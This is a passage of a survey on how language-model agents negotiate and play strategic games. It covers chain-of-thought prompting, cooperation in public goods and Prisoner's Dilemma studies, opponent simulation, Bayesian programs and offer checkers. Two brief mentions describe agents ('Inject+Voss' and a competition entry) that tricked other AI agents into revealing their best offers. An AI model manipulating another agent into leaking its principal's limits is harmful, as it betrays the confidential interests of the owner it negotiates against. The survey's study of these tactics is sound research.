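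The overall winner, "NegoMate", used chain-of-thought prompting. Its prompt had the agent prepare for each negotiation by analysing its role and goals, weighing the issues, setting a price range and a walk-away point, considering the other side's priorities, and comparing possible strategies. The prompt also included safeguards to keep this analysis from the other agent. NegoMate reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, among the highest rates in the competition. It ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value, the 93rd for claiming it and the 97th for how satisfied the other agents were.

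NegoMate's results show that its prompt as a whole worked well against the other entries. The results are much weaker evidence for chain-of-thought prompting, because Vaccaro and colleagues singled out NegoMate after it won. The researchers did not compare it with a version that omitted the reasoning, or report how prompts with written reasoning did on average. The preparation, the reasoning and the safeguards could each account for some of NegoMate's success.

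NegoMate's advantage may also depend on the model. GPT-4o-mini has no reasoning mode, and it often accepted loss-making contracts in Liang and Xu's game. Telling such a model to work out when to walk away may prevent errors that a stronger model would rarely make. NegoMate's advantage might therefore shrink if every agent in the tournament ran on a model that already plans before making an offer.

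### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers count as instructions. Anthropic's analysis of Project Deal sorted people by whether they had asked their agents to be aggressive. Such a request covers how an agent behaves, but not what it should offer or when it should stop. A strategy like NegoMate's covers those decisions, and the Camry playbook also had to work in different situations. A weak effect of tone in Project Deal is therefore compatible with a strong effect of strategy elsewhere. More detailed instructions don't guarantee better results, though. The template for trading concessions didn't help Qwen3-235B.

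In some experiments, the prompts also differed more from one another. In Project Deal, every prompt came from a short interview with Claude, which probably reduced the differences between skilled and unskilled prompt writers. Competitors in Vaccaro and colleagues' study had five days to test and revise their final entries, and could win prizes. Their entries ranged from an agent that acted as a therapist to one that tried to trick the other agent into revealing its offers. Because the prompts varied so much and every agent used the same model, instructions were bound to account for most of the lasting differences between agents.

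The competition compared whole prompts fairly, because all of them faced the same opponents, but it did not isolate the effects of warmth, dominance or chain of thought. People who write warm prompts may also know more about negotiation or give their agents clearer goals. To isolate warmth, an experimenter would have to write a warmer and a colder version of the same prompt, with the same strategy and price limits, and run both against the same opponents.

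Comparing the effect of instructions with the effect of the model would require an experiment that gives several prompts to several models. The re-runs in Project Swap come closest, but they used only Claude models and one kind of good. Bergemann and colleagues gave every model in their tournament the same expert strategy prompt. This keeps differences in instructions from distorting the comparison between models, but it can't show how much the prompt helped.

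How much a prompt helps can depend on the model, so there may be no single ranking of models and instructions. For example, Hua and colleagues' game-theoretic workflow helped Claude 3 Opus more reliably than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An agent's owner may therefore need to retest its instructions after changing models.

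## Step-by-step reasoning in other strategic games

It can be hard to tell why a negotiation went badly. A buyer may have miscalculated what an offer was worth or misjudged how the seller would reply. It may also have pursued its own profit skilfully but reduced the pair's combined gain, as some models did once they knew each other's exact values. Simpler games make these causes easier to separate because players have fewer moves and researchers can work out what each move should earn.

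### Taking turns

In the game Battle of the Sexes, two players want to do the same thing but disagree about what. If both choose football, the first player gets 10 points and the second gets 7. If both choose ballet, these scores are reversed. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. People who play repeatedly often alternate between football and ballet, which earns each of them 8.5 points per round on average.

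Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a simple program that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 chose its own preferred option every time, so it matched the program in only half the rounds and earned 50 points. Taking turns would have earned it 85.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move, it got the pattern right from round five onwards, or from round three if it was only watching. But it didn't use this knowledge to choose its own move, much like the car sellers who knew the buyer's priorities but got little in return for their concessions. Akata and colleagues then wrote a prompt that made GPT-4 predict the other player's move before choosing its own, which they call social chain-of-thought. With this prompt, GPT-4 started taking turns in round five.

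This result compares prompted reasoning with no written reasoning at all, because the standard prompt allowed GPT-4 only a one-token answer. An ordinary instruction to think step by step might have worked just as well.

The researchers also tested the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players get 8 points each if both cooperate and 5 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. When a partner defected once and then cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 never cooperated again. This unforgiving strategy earned it 10 points per round instead of 8. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance how this partner would behave, it defected in every round. But it started cooperating again when they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes.

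Finally, 195 people played ten rounds of each game against GPT-4, with or without social chain-of-thought prompting. In the Battle of the Sexes, people scored higher against the prompted version, with an estimated effect of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.15), and the two players chose the same option more often. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the effect on people's scores was only 0.10 (−0.31 to 0.51), although mutual cooperation became slightly more common. The prompt made GPT-4 a better partner in the Battle of the Sexes, but these scores don't show whether GPT-4 itself earned more. It may have lost points by taking turns with people who would otherwise have given in.

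Predicting the opponent is less useful when a model can't work out a good reply. In *Game of Thoughts*, Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-2-70B to explain what its opponent would probably play and then choose its own strategy. The games included Colonel Blotto, in which players divide their forces among several battlefields, and all-pay auctions, in which even losing bidders pay. The model's strategies were weak and easy to exploit, with or without this chain-of-thought prompt.

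### When correct reasoning leaves everyone worse off

In a public goods game, good reasoning by each player can harm the whole group. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a version in which four players start with 100 points each and either keep them or contribute them to a shared pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among the four players. A contribution of 100 points therefore becomes 200, and each player, including the contributor, gets 50.

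| Other players who contribute | Payoff from keeping | Payoff from contributing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 150 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 150 |
| 3 | 250 | 200 |

Keeping the points earns a player 50 more in every row. But each player ends with 100 if all four keep their points and 200 if all four contribute. A player who does the arithmetic correctly and predicts the others perfectly can still choose to keep. Extra reasoning can therefore lower everyone's payoff if players would otherwise have contributed out of habit.

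Li and Shirado found this effect with chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of 100 one-round games when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it wrote out 15 reasoning steps first. Most of the drop came within the first five or six steps. Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut contributions by 57.7%.

The prompt did not include an instruction to maximise points, so the reasoning may have changed GPT-4o's goal as well as its calculation. In one trial, the list of steps GPT-4o wrote ended with considering uncertainty and ensuring self-interest. Negotiation prompts usually state whose interests the agent should serve, so reasoning is less likely to change the agent's goal in negotiations.

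Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with reasoning models. The table shows how many times out of 100 each cooperated.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Public goods game | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96 → 20 | 95 → 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100 → 2 | 96 → 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23 → 0 | 3 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off → on | 99 → 93 | 100 → 96 |

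Cooperation fell in every comparison, but only slightly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only model that played both with and without reasoning. Much of the fall in the other comparisons could therefore come from how developers trained the reasoning models rather than from reasoning during the game.

In a repeated version, groups of four played ten rounds without knowing how many there would be. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of only o1 earned 740. These figures appear to measure the points that contributions added to the group's total. Each contribution adds 100, so full cooperation would add 4,000 over ten rounds. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed. But GPT-4o contributed less as the game went on, and groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. As with Hua and colleagues' negotiation workflow, an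 agent can beat its partner while the pair or group does badly.

### Paying to punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would pay to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a similar game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared them out. Agents could also join a group whose members each had 20 more tokens for rewarding or punishing one another. Rewarding an agent cost one token and gave it one, while punishing an agent cost one and took three from it. Full cooperation would earn each agent 52 tokens per round, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

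| Model | Average contribution | Average payoff per round | Agents contributing 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.71 | 46.83 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 48.07 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 41.40 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 39.83 | 69% |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 43.49 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 43.71 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 41.47 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 36.95 | 30% |

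The reasoning models contributed less than the ordinary ones. The explanation in o1-mini's output for one round was that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, since its group had no way to enforce cooperation. The calculation was correct, but groups of o1-mini earned slightly less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone.

o3-mini's results complicate the claim that reasoning makes models selfish. As its reasoning effort increased, its average contribution rose from 9.28 to 12.57, but its payoff fell. This is probably because it punished more often relative to how often it rewarded, and each token spent on punishment lowers the group's total payoff by four. GPT-4o-mini also punished fairly often, and it earned less than o1-preview despite contributing much more. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from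 a single run, so neither is reliable alone.

### Cooperation in newer models

Two 2026 studies of newer models in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma suggest that reasoning does not generally make models less cooperative, though neither study repeated the public goods experiments.

De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 against scripted partners over 20 rounds. Mutual cooperation earned each player 5 points and mutual defection 3, while a lone defector got 7 and the other player 2. The models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners, who always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. They cooperated 18% of the time with extortionate partners, who cooperated just enough to keep the other player cooperating. Three older models without a reasoning mode cooperated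 less with generous partners, about 74% of the time.

The older models also often failed to compute a good move in a control game where cooperating always gives both players a higher payoff. They cooperated only about 60% of the time, apparently because they were trying to match the other player, while the newer models cooperated every time. Reasoning during the game may not fully explain this improvement. The newer models still did better than the older ones when de Melo and colleagues reduced the newer models' thinking, so some of the improvement probably comes from training.

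The models differed most in the last round, when the other player can no longer retaliate against a defection. Against generous partners, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, but not always if it had a bad one. An opponent who knows which model it is facing could exploit this, for example by cooperating with Claude for 19 rounds and then defecting, which earns 7 points instead of 5 in the last round.

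*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models across 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer explained more of the variation than its reasoning ability did. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time with thinking turned off and 26.5% with it on. This drop is far smaller than the one from GPT-4o to o1 and is consistent with the small change in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

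A model's cooperation rate is also a poor guide to how it will bargain. In games where two players each demand part of a fixed sum, Affonso found that models asked for 32% to 51% whether or not they cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The two behaviors may still be somewhat related, since OpenAI's newest models demanded more than Anthropic's. But an owner can't assume that a cooperative model will give away surplus in a negotiation or that a selfish one will haggle well.

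### One move against an unknown opponent

In a one-shot game, a player can't learn from earlier rounds, so its choice depends entirely on what it expects the other player to do. In *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues tested 22 models from 2025 or earlier on 13 such games, with 30 trials of each. In one game, the players get 8 points each if both choose the first option and 5 each if both choose the second. If they choose differently, the one who chose the first gets nothing and the other gets 7. The first option is therefore better only if the other player has a more than 5/6 chance of choosing it too.

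The researchers estimated each model's depth of reasoning, τ, from its choices. Their method assumes that a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player responds to random play, and players at higher levels respond to a mixture of the levels below them. It also assumes that players make mistakes, but fewer at higher levels. τ is the average level that best fits the model's choices. The table gives τ for three reasoning models and the style of reasoning that Jia and colleagues found in each model's written traces.

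| Model | Competitive game | Cooperation game | Mixed-motive game | Main style of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 | Choose the option with the best worst case |
| o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 | Predict the other player's move and respond to it |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 | Assume the other player will pursue its own payoff |

o1's focus on its worst case suits games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, because the opponent then has a reason to aim for that outcome. In the cooperation game, o1 chose the second option, writing that it guaranteed at least 5 points, even though the first could earn 8. That is reasonable against an unpredictable stranger, but two players who reason this way each miss out on 3 points. DeepSeek-R1 has the opposite weakness, since it rarely considers that an opponent might try to hurt it.

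A model with a higher τ does not necessarily earn more. Against a random opponent, the first option in the cooperation game is worth 4 points on average and the second is worth 6, so a level-1 player favours the second, as do players at every higher level. The method therefore assigns a higher τ to models that settle for 5 points and, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mixed-motive game, to models that defect consistently. Jia and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 does well in mixed-motive games because its training favoured mutual benefit, but a high score in those games points towards defection.

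Chain-of-thought prompting had mixed effects. In the basic competitive game, it raised τ most for Claude 3 Opus and lowered it most for GPT-4o. The researchers attribute Opus's gain to choosing the option with the best worst case, and GPT-4o's drop to assuming that the opponent would try to minimise its payoff. These are nearly the same idea, so the explanation is not very convincing. Longer reasoning didn't help consistently either. Both o1 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote their shortest traces in the type of game where they did best, perhaps because those games were easier for them.

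To separate reasoning from the effect of context, Jia and colleagues also gave the models demographic identities that didn't affect the payoffs. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus had higher τ when told they were female, for example, while Gemini 2.0 had lower τ when told it was homosexual or bisexual. So τ isn't a fixed property of a model, and irrelevant details in a negotiating agent's prompt might also change how it negotiates.

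### Auctions, bluffs and a limited budget

A long game tests whether a model can keep computing and predicting well while its situation changes. In *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026), four players compete for sets of four animal cards over 50 to 60 turns. A player's score is the total value of its completed sets multiplied by how many it completed. Sheep, goats and pigs are worth 250, 350 and 650, so completing all three scores 1,250 × 3 = 3,750. This is more than the two most valuable sets, horses and cows, which score 1,800 × 2 = 3,600.

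Players buy animals at auction or challenge an opponent who holds the same kind of animal. The challenger offers face-down money cards, some of which may be worth nothing. The opponent can take the cards unseen and give up animals, or make a hidden counteroffer. After a counteroffer, the players exchange their money, and whoever offered more wins the animals. A worthless offer therefore succeeds only if the opponent accepts it or has no money to beat it.

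Müller and Müller tested seven inexpensive models against one another and against three simple programs. In the main comparison, Gemini 3 Flash ranked first, winning 72.9% of its games. The program TrackerAgent ranked second, ahead of the other six models. It counted the cards, estimated how much money each opponent had, and bid just above that amount. The models received the same observable information in their prompts, but none tracked it as well.

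Some models failed at basic calculation. In 1.2% of auctions, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which came last, bid more money than it had, while the programs never did. In one game, it challenged an opponent for a goose when it had no money cards left, and the opponent won with a bid of 10. DeepSeek-V3.2 once raised its own bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds in which nobody else was bidding. It seems not to have noticed the lack of competition, but the programs also often raised their own bids, so Müller and Müller do not count every such raise as a mistake.

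Gemini 3 Flash adjusted its play to its opponents. It made worthless offers to players with no money and offered more than 500 to wealthy ones when a valuable animal was at stake. It once paid far more than an animal's face value to complete a fourth set, which raised its score by about 1,800 points because of the multiplier.

The amount of reasoning did not predict success. Gemini 3 Flash wrote about 1,500 tokens per call, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote about 80 and was the second-best model. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the most and came ninth out of ten. These comparisons between different models don't show what more reasoning would do for any one of them. All seven models ran at low reasoning effort and updated a private scratchpad each turn, and the experiment included no frontier models. More reasoning might prevent some of the models' errors, but the programs avoided overbidding with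 a few simple rules. The programs also had the advantage of exact data, while the models had to extract the state of the game from text.

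## Adding calculation and search to the model's reasoning

In Müller and Müller's card game, a program with a few simple rules beat six of the seven language models. Without changing the model's weights, a designer can have a program or a structured search choose the offer while the model reads and writes the messages.

### What a planned sequence of offers is worth

Suppose a buyer values an item at 100, and the seller has a fixed minimum price that the buyer doesn't know. The buyer estimates the chance that the seller would accept each of three prices. If the buyer can make only one offer, its expected profit from offering a given price is the profit at that price times the chance that the seller accepts.

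| Only offer | Profit if accepted | Chance of acceptance | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 45 | 0.2 | 9 |
| 65 | 35 | 0.6 | 21 |
| 75 | 25 | 0.9 | 22.5 |

The best single offer is 75. But if a refusal doesn't end the talks, the buyer can offer 55, then 65, then 75. A seller who accepts the first offer above its limit will agree at 55 with probability 0.2, at 65 with probability 0.4 and at 75 with probability 0.3. This plan is worth 0.2 × 45 + 0.4 × 35 + 0.3 × 25 = 9 + 14 + 7.5 = 30.5 to the buyer, 8 more than the single offer. The deal rate is 90% either way, so the extra 8 comes from the seller.

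To value the plan correctly, the buyer has to update its probabilities after each refusal. Once the seller has refused 55, the chance that it will accept 65 falls from 0.6 to 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. A buyer that kept using the original probabilities would value the plan at 33, because it would not account for the most flexible sellers having already accepted.

Delay makes the plan less attractive. If each extra round multiplies the value of a deal by δ, the three-offer plan is worth 9 + 14δ + 7.5δ², which is 27.68 when δ is 0.9. Starting at 65 and then offering 75 is then slightly better, at 21 + 7.5δ = 27.75. When δ is 0.5, this shorter plan is worth 24.75, only 2.25 more than offering 75 at once.

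The advantage also shrinks if sellers expect better offers and wait for them. A seller with a limit of 50 earns 5 by accepting 55, but 25 by waiting for 75. If half of the sellers who would have accepted an early offer wait instead, the three-offer plan is worth 26.5 without delay costs. If they all wait, it is worth 22.5, the same as a single offer of 75, and any delay cost makes it worse than the single offer. A search over offers can therefore choose the wrong plan if it mispredicts how the seller will respond.

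### A fixed schedule of offers

*Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2024) presented an early system that made no predictions. It also tested 14 models as buyers of 930 Amazon products. The seller's limit was the lowest price on record, and the buyer's budget was 80% of the highest. Every model wrote a private thought before each move and was told to stay within budget, but all 14 lost money overall against a seller running on GPT-3.5. GPT-4 lost the least, though its first bid averaged 90% of its budget, which left little room for profit.

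The researchers' remedy, OG-Narrator, calculates the price with a formula and has the model write only the accompanying message. On turn t of a maximum T, the buyer offers (0.5 + 0.5t/T) times its budget, or accepts if the seller is already asking for no more than that. With a budget of 100 and ten turns, the offers start at 50 and rise by 5 each turn. When a profitable deal was possible, OG-Narrator raised the deal rate of the small model Yi-6B from 27% to 83%. Phi-2, a model without chat training, properly completed 890 negotiations with OG-Narrator, up from 47 without it.

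The seller was a weak opponent. With the schedule, Yi-6B's profit averaged almost twice the gap between the two limits, which is possible only if the seller often sold at a loss. The buyer's opening offer was 40% of the product's highest price, while the seller's limit averaged 51%. A seller that checked offers against its own limit would have refused many of these deals, and one that knew the schedule could wait until the last turn, when the offer reaches the buyer's whole budget. Xia and colleagues didn't test a prompt that told the model to open at half its budget, so some of the improvement may not have required a separate program.

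Later systems choose the offer more flexibly. *FishBargain* (2025) describes an agent for sellers on the second-hand marketplace Xianyu. A planner picks the type of move, and if the move needs a price, the agent draws one at random from a range based on the buyer's latest offer and the seller's lowest acceptable price. *ASTRA* (2025) handles several issues at once, using linear programming, a method for maximising a weighted sum under constraints, to find Pareto-efficient offers. It reports better results than its baselines against a variety of partners. Cosentino and colleagues' template for trading concessions left out this calculation. However, ASTRA's offers can be efficient in practice only if the agent has the partner's priorities right.

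### Advice from earlier games

Another early method let the model choose its offers but gave it advice between games. In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (2023), Fu, Khot and colleagues had models haggle over a balloon, with the seller always opening at $20 and the buyer at $10. After each game, another copy of the player's model acted as a critic and made three suggestions. The player then played again against a GPT-3.5 opponent with no record of earlier games, while its own prompt included the old transcript and the advice.

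| Seller | Average price before advice | After the critic's advice | After random human advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | $16.26 | $17.03 | $16.83 |
| Claude Instant 1.0 | $14.74 | $15.98 | $16.33 |
| Claude 1.3 | $15.40 | $16.98 | $16.89 |

The last column shows the results when the seller received three suggestions picked at random from ten that the researchers had written in advance. These worked about as well as the critic's, so the sellers seem to have gained from general bargaining advice rather than from having their own mistakes analyzed. Buyers were harder to improve. The two weaker models lowered their average price by only $0.20 and $0.50, while Claude 1.3 and GPT-4 lowered theirs by $1.20 and $3.00.

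Over five games, GPT-4 kept getting better prices, but sellers failed to reach a deal more often. The average price leaves out those failures. For a seller whose limit is $10, raising the average price from $16 to $17 increases expected profit only if the deal rate falls by less than a seventh. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback based on calculated utility instead, and reports better negotiation from both prompting and fine-tuning.

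### Simulating the opponent before each offer

Past negotiations can also help an agent predict what its opponent will do. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) studied agents that negotiate with the same opponent many times. The researchers first tried seven prompts, with personas such as "cunning", "fully rational" and "tit-for-tat", but none was consistently best against the others. Seeing the history of earlier negotiations was also not enough for a model to adapt. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated 20 times, the average results in the last five were mostly about the same as in the first five.

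Their method adds a search to each of the agent's turns:

1. A language model reads the earlier negotiations, summarises how the opponent behaves and plays the opponent's part. When it is unsure how the opponent would reply, it assumes a reply that favours the agent, which encourages the agent to try new things.
2. The agent lists several distinct strategies, five by default, and writes an offer and a message for each.
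3. For each candidate, the agent's ordinary model and the simulated opponent play out the rest of the negotiation.
4. The agent sends the candidate that earned the most. When the real negotiation ends, its transcript joins the record for next time.

The method is based on smooth fictitious play, in which a player responds, with a little randomness, to the opponent's average past behaviour. In simple games with a fixed list of moves, a player who does this eventually earns, on average, about as much as the best single strategy would have earned in hindsight. That guarantee doesn't extend to a language model's guesses about an opponent's messages.

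Liu and colleagues also analyse how prediction errors add up. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the simulated value of a strategy is off by at most the sum of the errors in predicting each reply. They say an agent that chooses the strategy with the best simulated value can lose at most this same sum, but the correct limit is twice that. Suppose two equally profitable offers have real acceptance chances of 55% and 45%, and the simulation puts both at about 50%. Each estimate is off by about 5 points, but choosing the wrong offer lowers the chance of acceptance by 10 points.

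In the price game, the buyer's limit was 63 and the seller's was 43. The agent played against an opponent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and always moved second, which is a disadvantage in this game. The table shows the change in the agent's reward compared with the same model without any of these additions. "One chain of thought" means prompting the model to propose strategies, simulate both sides and choose, all in one response. "Evaluator" means using another call to the model to pick the best candidate without simulating the replies.

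| Model and role | Reasoning mode | One chain of thought | Evaluator | Opponent simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | +2.0 | 0.0 | +0.7 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, seller | −1.5 | +1.4 | +2.1 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3, buyer | −0.4 | +2.6 | +4.1 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3, seller | +11.2 | +11.1 | +18.1 | +18.5 |
| Llama 3.3, buyer | – | +0.3 | −1.8 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.3, seller | – | +5.3 | +10.6 | +14.7 |

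Opponent simulation came first in every row, and in 11 of 12 comparisons counting a resource-swapping game. But each figure is an average of ten runs with a margin of error of about one to three points, so several of the leads could be chance. The methods scored about the same with Claude, and the evaluator did just as well as simulation with Qwen3 as a seller. Simulation's advantage is clearest with Qwen3 as a buyer. The paper doesn't state the table's units, but if they are percentages of the 20 available, as the scale of its charts suggests, simulation improved that buyer's price by about 2 over the baseline.

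The search also needed candidates that differed from one another, because simulating five versions of the same offer gives the agent nothing useful to compare. When the agent generated its five candidates independently, without first listing distinct strategies, simulation changed the buyers' results by only −1.2 for Claude, +1.6 for Qwen3 and −1.8 for Llama.

More computation helped up to a point. In a separate test with Gemini, two candidates per turn improved the reward by 4.3 and used about 6 times as many tokens as the baseline. Four candidates improved it by 12.1 with about 11 times the tokens. Ten candidates improved it by only slightly more, 12.7, with about 29 times the tokens. The simulations can run at the same time, so the user's wait doesn't have to grow as fast as the number of tokens. These results don't compare opponent simulation with other methods given the same number of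 tokens, so part of its advantage may come from using more tokens.

A prompt alone can provide some of the benefit of simulating the opponent separately. Liu and colleagues also tested Gemini against opponents running on Claude, Qwen and Llama. Averaged over the three, opponent simulation added 6.0 to Gemini's reward as a buyer and 4.7 as a seller. Prompting Gemini to do the whole simulation in one chain of thought added 4.4 and 2.1, while its ordinary reasoning mode changed the results by −0.4 and +0.7. Individual results varied a lot, but the averages suggest that what the model reasoned about mattered more than whether it reasoned at length. The separate simulation may still do better because the model playing the opponent has only that task and has no information about which strategy the agent favors.

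Negotiating repeatedly with a seller whose limit never changes is easier than negotiating with a stranger, because the agent can narrow down the limit with each deal. Liu and colleagues also tested the method with a new limit drawn for the opponent before each negotiation, and it still worked well. In the resource game, the pair's total was highest when both agents used the method, so the search created value as well as claiming it. The method is less useful in a first meeting, when there are no past negotiations to learn from.

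### People, language models and a Bayesian program

An experiment with people gives a rough measure of what explicit calculation adds to a lightly prompted model. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recruited 216 people to trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player had private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. Each player proposed three trades per game, such as four blue chips for three green ones. If both other players accepted, the computer picked one of them at random to make the trade.

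The researchers then ran the same games with groups in which every player was the same, either GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro (both from 2024) or a Bayesian program. The program is given the range that the private values come from. For each possible trade, it multiplies its own gain by the chance that someone will accept, as in the example of the buyer choosing a single offer of 55, 65 or 75. After each reply, it rules out any values that would have led to a different answer.

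The table shows the group's total gains as a percentage of the highest possible total that leaves nobody worse off.

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, choosing among several proposals | 68% | 64% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, choosing among several proposals | 45% | 43% | 33% |
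| Bayesian program | 74% | 80% | 73% |

With three or four colours, the program captured 18 to 19 points more of the possible gains than GPT-4o with its basic prompt. With two colours, its lead could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Having the model generate several proposals and pick one barely helped, perhaps because the model still had to guess which would work.

The models' weakness was in the trades they proposed. When another player offered a trade, the prompt included the exact amount the model would gain or lose by accepting. But in the three-colour games, GPT-4o's successful proposals earned it only $0.44 on average, compared with $1.21 for people and $3.17 for the Bayesian program. GPT-4o typically offered more chips than it asked for. The Bayesian program asked for more than it offered, and other players often refused, but the trades they accepted earned it enough to make up for the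 refusals. Using a reasoning model did not necessarily help. Qian and colleagues also tested o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about 90% of these models' offers exchanged one chip for one other chip.

The comparison favours the program in two ways. Qian and colleagues wrote it specifically for this game, and it assumes that others accept any trade that benefits them, which is always true in a group of its own copies. It might do worse against people, who sometimes refuse a profitable trade because it seems unfair. On the other hand, the program evaluates only the current trade, so one that also searched over later offers might gain more. The language models wrote only a few sentences of reasoning before each proposal, so the comparison is a weak test of what a detailed prompt could achieve.

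### Rules for the messages

A program can also check offers without choosing them. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, August 2026) tested whether stricter message formats lead to better deals. Two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. Giving each agent all of the good it prefers produces a total value of 400, the maximum, while splitting both goods evenly produces 300, or 75% of the maximum.

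Albayaydh and Zhao ran each of three versions of a negotiation 30 times with two small open-weight models. In the unstructured version, the agents chatted freely. In the structured version, they had to send offers and acceptances in a fixed format. The third version added a program that checked every message and returned any that broke the rules.

| Model | Message format | Agreements | Share of possible value in a deal | Standard deviation |
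|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unstructured | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured and checked | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Unstructured | 93% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Structured | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Structured and checked | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

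The rise in agreements is smaller than it looks. The researchers read the three failed chats from Llama 3.1 and found that two had ended in agreements the software failed to recognise, so the real agreement rate was about 97%. A fixed format prevents that mistake. It also seems to have helped Llama 4 Scout find better trades, but the unstructured prompt differed in other ways too. For example, it didn't tell the model to look for trades that benefit both sides.

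Checking the messages made Llama 3.1's results more consistent but did not clearly raise either model's average. Even in the best condition, the pair missed about a sixth of the possible value. The checker allows an even split of both goods because it breaks no rule. *TradeWar* (2026), a benchmark for trade negotiations between agents, uses a similar checker, which blocks offers with invalid terms but does not stop an agent from signing a valid deal that is bad for it.

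Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is always the best strategy under these rules, because the bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price. Even so, not every model did this consistently. With a true value of 90, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions, while Llama 3.1 did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. The item still went to the bidder who valued it most every time, since the next-highest value was only 65. Against a rival who valued the item at 80, a bid of 75 would have lost a worthwhile purchase.

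### Where the strategy comes from

One objection to these systems is that they move the strategy outside the model, so a language model that writes a polite message around a price from a formula has not become a better bargainer. In Xia and colleagues' experiment, Phi-2 could barely complete a negotiation alone, but with the schedule it earned more in total than any of the six other models that used the schedule, including much larger ones. The researchers suggest that having the model work out the offers itself might be more flexible and effective.

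The objection matters when evaluating chain-of-thought prompting itself, because the separate program does the calculations. But someone selling a bike cares about the price and whether the deal closes, so they should judge the whole agent. A separate program may also protect the seller in a way that better reasoning can't. If the seller's limit is stored only in the program, a buyer can't trick the model into revealing it, as "Inject+Voss" did with other agents' best offers.

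An evaluation of the whole agent should also include what the program can't handle. The Bayesian program needs a complete list of the goods, the range of their possible values and a rule for when other players accept an offer. If a car buyer offers to collect the car a week early, a search that covers only the price can't value that offer. Opponent simulation is more flexible because the language model can propose and simulate any kind of deal, but the agent still needs a way to score the result. The score has to reflect what the owner wants, which the agents in Anthropic's book exchange often got wrong.

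## Training agents on the results of their negotiations

When an agent is trained on the results of its negotiations, the model learns a strategy instead of relying on one written in the prompt. The model still reasons in a private scratchpad before each message, but the results of thousands of earlier negotiations have shaped that reasoning. Even if a trained model bargains far better than a prompted one, a better prompt might have closed some of the gap.

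### A buyer rewarded for its surplus share

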